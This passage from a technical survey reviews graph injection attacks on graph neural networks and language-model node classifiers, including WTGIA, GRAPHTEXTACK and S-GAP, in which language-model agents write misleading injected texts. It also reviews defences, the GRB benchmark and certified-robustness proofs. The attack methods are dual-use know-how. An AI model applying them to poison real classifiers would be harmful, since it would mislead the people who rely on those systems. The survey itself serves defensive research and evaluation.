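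The bound also covers only one target, whereas an injected paper in the Cora tests links to as many as 20 real papers and has to share enough words with each. That may be why the defence did better in practice than the bound suggests. Under WTGIA, EGNNGuard, the fast version of GNNGuard by Chen and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 79% to 82% on Cora, compared with 84.6% on the clean graph. On Pubmed, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to between 62% and 66%. This drop is odd because the word lists alone had left accuracy at 81% or more, so some setting may have differed between the two tests.

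Layer normalisation helped less against text-level attacks than against attacks on embeddings, though it still raised accuracy on Cora from 48% to 68% in one variant. This defence counters abnormally large vectors, which real text doesn't produce.

### Changing the encoder

The defender can choose the encoder after the attacker has submitted the text. Lei and colleagues encoded the same injected texts in several ways and trained a GCN on each version of Cora. SentenceBERT is another language model that outputs dense vectors. For one way of placing edges, the accuracies in per cent were:

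| Injected text | Bag of words | GTR | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted, with HAO | 84.85 | 65.67 | 85.07 |
| WTGIA | 48.32 | 78.15 | 80.39 |

Each attack works well only against the encoder it was designed for. Inverted text contains few words from the bag-of-words dictionary, so its vector is almost all zeros. It doesn't even transfer from GTR to SentenceBERT, although both encode whole sentences. In WTGIA, the attacker optimises which words appear, and the language model determines what the sentences mean.

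The strongest WTGIA variant on Cora also transferred worst. It lowered accuracy to 35.33% with a bag of words but only to 83.77% with GTR, within four points of the clean figure. The gap was smaller on ogbn-arxiv, where 1,500 injected papers lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 54.0% with a bag of words and from 72.4% to 65.1% with GTR. On a network of Reddit users, the same text lowered accuracy by eight points for a bag-of-words model and by little more than one for a GTR model.

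Encoders based on language models also seem to resist a related attack that alters existing texts before training. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), the most robust encoders kept the topics in Pubmed in clearly separate clusters, and linked papers stayed more alike than they did with simpler encoders. Because the study doesn't cover injected texts, it supports the transfer results only indirectly.

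### Classifying by text alone

A defender can also skip the graph neural network and ask a language model for a paper's topic. The model reads the paper's text, the list of topics and, if the defender wishes, some of the neighbours' texts. Lei and colleagues tested this against the strongest version of WTGIA on each dataset, without giving the model any labelled examples. Its accuracies in per cent were:

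| What the language model reads | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper and its neighbours, no attack | 78.64 | 69.18 | 89.80 |
| The paper and its neighbours, after WTGIA | 74.81 | 67.71 | 89.30 |
| The paper alone | 67.90 | 59.53 | 89.80 |

On Pubmed, the language model performs as well without the neighbours as with them, and better than the GCN does on the clean graph. An injection attacker cannot change a paper's own text, and so has almost no way to reduce the language model's performance.

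Without the neighbours, the language model reaches 67.9% accuracy on Cora, about 19 points below a GCN on the clean graph. Lei and colleagues regard this figure as a floor, since a defender can classify from the text alone if an attack pushes accuracy lower. But changing the encoder would be a better response to WTGIA on Cora. A GCN with GTR embeddings kept 77% to 84% accuracy under the injected texts, which is higher than the language model's accuracy with or without neighbours. This works only if the attacker hasn't prepared for GTR.

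### Language models as attackers

*Navigating the Black Box*, from June 2025, returns to prompting but adds a way to choose among the results. The attacker knows the true labels of about a tenth of the test nodes and trains a small GCN on them. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes several candidate texts for each injected node. They have to stay within the dataset's subject but differ from the target, and some of the prompts include existing texts as examples to imitate or avoid. The attacker then keeps the candidate with the lowest value of

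$$(1 - \lambda)\cos(x_t, x_a) + \lambda \sum_i w_i \cos(x_i, x_a)$$

where $x_t$ and $x_a$ are the embeddings of the target and the injected node, $x_i$ that of a node near the target, and $w_i$ that node's importance for the small GCN's prediction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the target counts nine times as much as its surroundings.

The tests used two networks of Amazon products, history books and fitness items, and measured the share of correctly classified targets that the attack flipped. With five injected nodes per target and one edge each, the success rates in per cent were:

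| Attack | Books, GCN | Fitness, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA (embeddings) | 40.4 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 5.1 |
| WTGIA | 16.6 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| Unselected text on the subject | 25.6 | 32.9 | 29.0 | 49.6 |
| *Navigating the Black Box* | 25.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 78.9 |

The method far outperformed the other attacks on fitness items, but on books it did no better against a GCN than a language model writing freely on the subject. WTGIA's poor results are partly a transfer problem, because it optimises for bag-of-words features and the victim model used BERT embeddings.

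The attack did better against EGNNGuard than against an undefended GCN, even though it selects dissimilar text and EGNNGuard cuts links between dissimilar nodes. BERT embeddings taken straight from the pretrained model tend to be similar for almost any two texts, so the defence probably cut few links to injected text. It would still have cut links to TDGIA's free embeddings, and TDGIA's success rate did collapse. Five new neighbours are also a lot for one target, and the tests used up to 20.

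Ma, Trivedi and Koutra designed *GRAPHTEXTACK* as a poisoning attack that uses no surrogate model. The attacker queries the victim model and uses an evolutionary search, much like GANI's genetic algorithm, to choose each injected node's edges and class. The attacker then gives the node the features of real nodes from that class. Although the attack is meant for graphs with text, it generates no new text, and its features are statistical, like GANI's.

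The search favours candidates with a high score

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{conf}} + \beta\,\mathrm{PR}$$

where $\mathrm{PR}$ is the injected node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $\Delta_{\text{conf}}$ is the average change in the model's highest class probability among nodes within two links. This is a loose stand-in for damage. If a paper goes from 70% for the right topic to 70% for a wrong one, the change is zero, while a model that becomes more certain of the right topic adds to the score. Even so, the term matters. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, removing it left the model's accuracy 5.5 points higher after an attack with the largest budget, while removing PageRank made a difference of only 0.6.

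The main victim was One-for-All, a graph model that uses a language model as its encoder. With the largest budget, $r = 0.05$, its accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | WikiCS | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.95 | 71.65 | 76.31 | 75.44 | 83.51 |
| GANI | 66.06 | 45.61 | 63.83 | 68.17 | 69.51 |
| WTGIA | 65.80 | 43.10 | 60.95 | 67.61 | 71.83 |
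| *GRAPHTEXTACK* | 62.02 | 42.05 | 61.35 | 66.61 | 69.05 |

It beat WTGIA on four of the five graphs, by 1 to 4 points. Because WTGIA never queries the victim, these small leads are weak evidence that the search itself helps. The more useful result is that injected nodes present during training can seriously harm a model with a language-model encoder, even when their features are copied from real nodes.

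### When a language model makes the prediction

Two papers from autumn 2026 test newer systems in which a language model takes part in classifying nodes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, ran WTGIA against 13 models that classify graphs they have never trained on. In some, a graph neural network makes the prediction. In others, a language model does so after reading the graph either as ordinary text or as *graph tokens*, vectors that a separate encoder produces for it. They also tested an attack in which a language model rewrites the texts of 10% to 40% of the test nodes. The average losses, as a percentage of each model's clean accuracy, were:

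| How the model predicts | Injection by WTGIA | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 19.22 | 8.28 |
| Language model, graph as text | 0.69 | 21.19 |
| Language model, graph tokens | 7.01 | 20.27 |

This fits the results of Lei and colleagues on Pubmed. A language model relies mostly on the node's own text, which injection does not change. The averages are rough, however, because some models were barely accurate even before the attack. One classified only 0.27% of nodes correctly on a network of children's books, so even a few extra mistakes would be a large relative loss.

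*S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed specifically for such systems. The attacker sees the clean graph and the training labels but cannot query the victim. Language-model agents plan what an injected text should share with the target and what misleading content it should add. They then write the text, test it on a surrogate graph neural network and revise the plan. Each target gets one injected node with at most two edges.

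Across four graphs and three victims that use graph tokens, the attack flipped 0.58% to 12.69% of the targets, with an average of 4.6%. WTGIA averaged 2.9%, *Navigating the Black Box* 2.8%, and an adaptation of Nettack, which doesn't work with text, 2.6%. Since such different methods did about equally well, many of these flips may come from adding any node at all. A test with random injected nodes would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one. When the same system could instead rewrite the target's text and change up to two of its links, it flipped 40.7% of the targets on average.

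Li and colleagues also had a language model rate how plausible the real and injected links were, given the texts at both ends. On Cora, it rated 67% of the real links and 69% of those from *S-GAP* highly, but only 4% of WTGIA's and 3% of those from *Navigating the Black Box*. An abstract can therefore be fluent but an unlikely neighbour for the paper it cites. On ogbn-products, even *S-GAP*'s links were less plausible than the real ones, with 27% rated highly compared with 52%.

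## Shared benchmarks and certified limits on the damage

Researchers who propose injection attacks usually design their own tests, so results from separate papers can rarely be used to rank the attacks. For example, two reproductions of TDGIA on Pubmed with the same budget differed by 20 points, which is larger than most reported improvements of new attacks over old ones.

Even a dataset's name does not settle which graph a paper used. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, describe Citeseer as 3,327 papers. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, give it 2,110, although the two papers share three authors. (The average degree in the earlier paper, 3.48, fits only the smaller version.)

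Papers also measure the damage differently. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 targets correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 20 of those 80. The same result could be reported as an accuracy loss of 20 points, a misclassification rate of 40% or an attack success rate of 25%.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng and colleagues built the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) in 2021 to test attacks and defences under the same conditions. The attacker has black-box access and a limited number of queries, and the defender sees the test nodes and injected nodes only after training.

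GRB has five graphs, listed here in order of size: versions of Cora and Citeseer with about 3,000 papers each, Flickr, Reddit, and the KDD Cup network. It applies the same arctangent normalisation to all five, which keeps every feature between −1 and 1, so an attacker cannot exploit a dataset with huge values.

The benchmark also controls for a node's degree, the number of edges it has. It sets aside the 5% of nodes with the lowest degree and the 5% with the highest, then divides the rest into three equal groups by degree. From each group it draws a test set containing a tenth of the graph's nodes, labeled easy, medium or hard to attack. On Cora, the attacker may add 20 nodes with up to 20 edges each to attack one of these sets, or 60 such nodes to attack all three together. On the KDD Cup network, the limits are 500 and 1,500 nodes, with up to 100 edges each.

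On that network, TDGIA ranked first among five attacks. Injected nodes with random features did about a third as much damage, so part of TDGIA's effect probably comes from adding nodes, whatever their features. Most of the weight in the score is on the best model, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each attack does against the strongest defence.

GRB includes two general defences that work with almost any graph neural network: layer normalisation, which several KDD Cup teams had used, and adversarial training. Adversarial training prepares the model for the attack itself by solving

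$$\min_\theta \; \max_{(A', X') \in B} \; L_{\text{train}}\bigl(f_\theta(A', X')\bigr)$$

where $B$ is the set of graphs that an attacker could produce within the budget. In practice, each training step first injects nodes that raise the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph. The inner attack is only an approximation, since finding the worst possible injection at every step would take far too long.

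Adversarial training was more effective than layer normalisation, and almost eliminated TDGIA's damage to a graph attention network. Layer normalisation takes much less computation because it needs no simulated attack, but it only counters abnormally large vectors.

GRB appears to be largely dormant. A December 2024 record of Zheng and colleagues' code repository lists the last change as 6 November 2023, and the newest announcement on the project's page dates from November 2021. Later studies have still used GRB's rules. On Cora, Chen and colleagues in 2022 and Lei and colleagues in 2024 both let the attacker inject 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, as GRB does for the full test set.

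Among newer test suites, the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues concentrates on modification attacks. Leirunlin's code for *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* tests both graph neural networks and language models on graphs with text, using WTGIA as well as attacks that change links or rewrite texts. Most designers of recent attacks still use their own tests, as Lan and Yuan did in July 2026.

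### From surviving attacks to ruling them out

A defence that ranks well on a benchmark has withstood the attacks in it, but may still fail against an attack designed for that defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tailored attacks to each of seven popular defences and broke most of the defences.

Newer defences of this kind cover more threats but have the same limitation. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) combines several graph neural networks that reach their decisions in different ways and uses a router to choose among them for each node. Its tests include injected nodes, altered links and *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most defences for these networks are heuristic and carry no guarantee.

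A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented, can change a given prediction. Successful attacks give a lower bound on the possible damage, and certificates give an upper bound. A failed attack gives neither, and a node without a certificate may still be safe.

The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions the proof protects.

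### Random deletion and a majority vote

Lai, Zhu and colleagues published the first certificate for general node classification under injection. It uses *randomised smoothing*, in which a model classifies many randomly altered copies of its input and takes a vote:

1. Make a large number of copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every edge with probability $p_e$, and strip every node of all its edges with probability $p_n$.
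2. Have a GCN, trained on similar copies, classify the target in each one.
3. Predict the class with the most votes.

An injected node can influence a vote only if at least one of its edges survives. It loses all of them if the procedure strips the node itself. Otherwise, each edge has to disappear separately, either by its own deletion or because the procedure strips the real node at its other end. An injected node with $d$ edges therefore has no influence with probability

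$$q = p_n + (1 - p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^d$$

For $b$ injected nodes, the probability that none of them has any influence is at least $q^b$. In those copies, the vote is the same as on a clean graph. In all the others, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every vote goes to the runner-up. If the leading class has a share $p_A$ of the clean votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, the prediction is safe when

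$$q^b\,p_A > q^b\,p_B + (1 - q^b), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_A - p_B > \frac{1 - q^b}{q^b}$$

This condition holds or fails regardless of the values of the injected features, so the argument covers binary words, optimised embeddings and generated text.

Take $p_e = p_n = 0.9$ and at most five edges per injected node. Then $q$ is 0.9951, and the condition becomes:

| Injected nodes | Chance that none has influence | Lead needed |
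|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.782 | 0.278 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0.634 |
| 141 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

Suppose 70% of the votes put a paper under neural networks and 20% under genetic algorithms. The lead is 0.5, which certifies the prediction against 82 injected nodes. The lead cannot exceed 1, so no prediction can be certified against more than 141.

Deleting nodes as well as edges makes a large difference. With edge deletion alone at the same rate, one injected node with five edges loses all of them with probability 0.59, and two such nodes lose all ten with probability 0.35, so the certificate could cover only one injected node.

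The theorem treats the removal of the injected edges as independent of the vote, but stripping a real node removes an injected edge and can also change how the model votes. A safer condition that does not assume independence is $p_A - p_B > 2(1 - q^b)$. Under this condition, the paper in the example would have a certificate against 58 injected nodes instead of 82. Lai, Pan and colleagues use a condition of this form in their later certificate.

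The vote shares are also estimates, based on 100,000 random copies in the main tests. Lai, Zhu and colleagues allow for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

### The price in clean accuracy

For attacks on a trained model, certified accuracy in per cent was:

| Graph and method | Edges per injected node | No injected nodes | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, deleting edges only | 5 | 80.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
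| Cora-ML, deleting nodes and edges | 5 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| Cora-ML, deleting nodes and edges | 10 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| Citeseer, deleting edges only | 5 | 70.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Citeseer, deleting nodes and edges | 5 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

An undefended GCN reached 81.6% on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer, so the certificate lowered clean accuracy by about eight points on Cora-ML and three on Citeseer.

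The certified figures barely fall as the budget grows because the deletion rates are so high. When both rates are 0.9, a real link survives only if the procedure keeps the link and the nodes at both ends, which happens one time in a thousand. A typical copy of Cora-ML keeps about eight of its roughly 8,000 links, so the model classifies almost every paper using only that paper's own words.

A network that ignores links is immune to injection at test time and needs no certificate. Lai, Zhu and colleagues therefore discard any setting in which the smoothed model is less accurate on clean data than such a network. This is the right baseline for every certificate of this kind, because the guarantee is useful only if using the links improves accuracy.

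### Certified and measured accuracy under poisoning

The method also covers poisoning if the defender trains a new model on every random copy, a requirement that limited Lai, Zhu and colleagues to 1,000 copies. Their better variant ignores a model's vote on a target that has lost all its links. On Cora-ML, its clean accuracy was 81.9%, and its certified accuracy was 66.6% against three injected nodes and 55.4% against ten, with up to five edges per injected node. However, the proof assumes that an attacker at most doubles a target's degree, so it does not cover an attack that adds several neighbours to a paper with one link, the kind of target that TDGIA selects.

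They also ran an actual attack, HAO, against the smoothed models and several older defences. The accuracies on Cora-ML in per cent were:

| Model | Clean | 10 injected nodes | 50 injected nodes | Certified for 10 | Certified for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.4 | None | None |
| GNNGuard | 79.2 | 78.8 | 74.5 | None | None |
| Smoothing, lower deletion rates | 81.4 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 0 | 0 |
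| Smoothing, higher deletion rates | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 53.3 | 2.1 |

In the last row, with 50 injected nodes, the attack reduces accuracy to 76.2%, while the certificate guarantees only that accuracy won't fall below 2.1%. The worst case lies somewhere between these figures, and a stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow the range.

The model in the third row was the most robust under HAO but has no guarantee, which is a reason not to choose a defence by its certificate alone.

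### One altered graph for all targets

The certificate above checks each target separately, as if the attacker could design a new graph for each one. A real attacker has to use the same set of injected nodes against all the targets. Lai, Pan and colleagues use this restriction to prove more about attacks on trained models.

Their *collective certificate* starts from the chance that a target receives any message from an injected node. Let $s = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$, and let $n_i$ be the number of paths with $i$ links from injected nodes to the target. For a network with $k$ layers, the chance is at most

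$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - s^i)^{n_i}$$

A target is safe if this bound is less than half the target's lead. With both deletion rates at 0.9, a message gets through a direct link 1% of the time and through a path of two links 0.01% of the time. An attacker then needs 29 direct links to threaten a target with a lead of 0.5. If 140 injected nodes have six edges each, the 840 edges are enough to threaten 28 such targets, so at least 72 out of 100 would be safe, ignoring the longer paths.

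In general, the defender has to find the placement of edges that threatens the most targets, which is NP-hard. Lai, Pan and colleagues allow fractional edges, which turns the problem into a linear programme that takes about a minute to solve. An attacker who can use fractional edges is at least as strong as one limited to whole edges, so the certificate remains valid but understates the model's robustness.

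They tested both certificates on 100 targets that the model already classified correctly, so the percentages below are not accuracies. Each injected node could have up to six edges on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

| Certificate | 20 nodes | 50 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, each target separately | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cora-ML, collective | 97.8 | 94.8 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
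| Citeseer, each target separately | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Citeseer, collective | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 81.2 |

The separate certificate guarantees nothing once $q^b$ falls below one half, which happens after 118 injected nodes on Cora-ML. The collective certificate weakens gradually as the budget grows, but it is slightly weaker than the separate one for small budgets, partly because of the fractional edges. A defender can compute both from the same votes and use whichever is stronger.

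### Certificates without sampling

Two methods from 2025 replace random copies with a fixed division of the graph. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) treats every link as two one-way links and uses a hash function to sort them into subgraphs by the node they start from, so all the links leading out of an injected node end up in the same subgraph. The model classifies the target once in each subgraph, and the final label is decided by majority vote.

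One injected node can change only one vote, however many links it has, so the guarantee needs no degree budget. If 45 of 60 subgraphs vote for the right topic and 10 for the runner-up, 17 injected nodes can at most narrow the vote to 28 against 27. The guarantee also has no sampling error.

It is also much faster. On Pubmed, certification took 43 seconds, compared with almost 17 hours for the method of Lai, Zhu and colleagues, though an undefended GCN made its predictions in 0.02 seconds. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML, from 86% to 82% on Pubmed, and from 72% to 68% on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products. On the Amazon network, it also made predictions take about 100 times as long.

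Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% with up to 200 altered nodes and edges. But tolerating 200 changed votes takes at least 400 subgraphs. On Cora-ML, each subgraph would contain about 42 one-way links among 2,995 papers, so these votes also depend almost entirely on the words in the papers.

This guarantee assumes that the model was trained on clean data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses poisoning by training a separate model on each subgraph, so that an injected node can corrupt only one of them. With 50 models, the certificate can cover at most 25 injected nodes. In the paper's tests with up to five edges per injected node, this method certified more nodes than either variant of random deletion. Training takes about 50 times as much computation, although the models can be trained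 in parallel.

Their proof assumes that injected nodes carry no training labels, so it does not cover NIPA, which relies partly on false labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, from November 2026, addresses attackers who corrupt labels as well as links.
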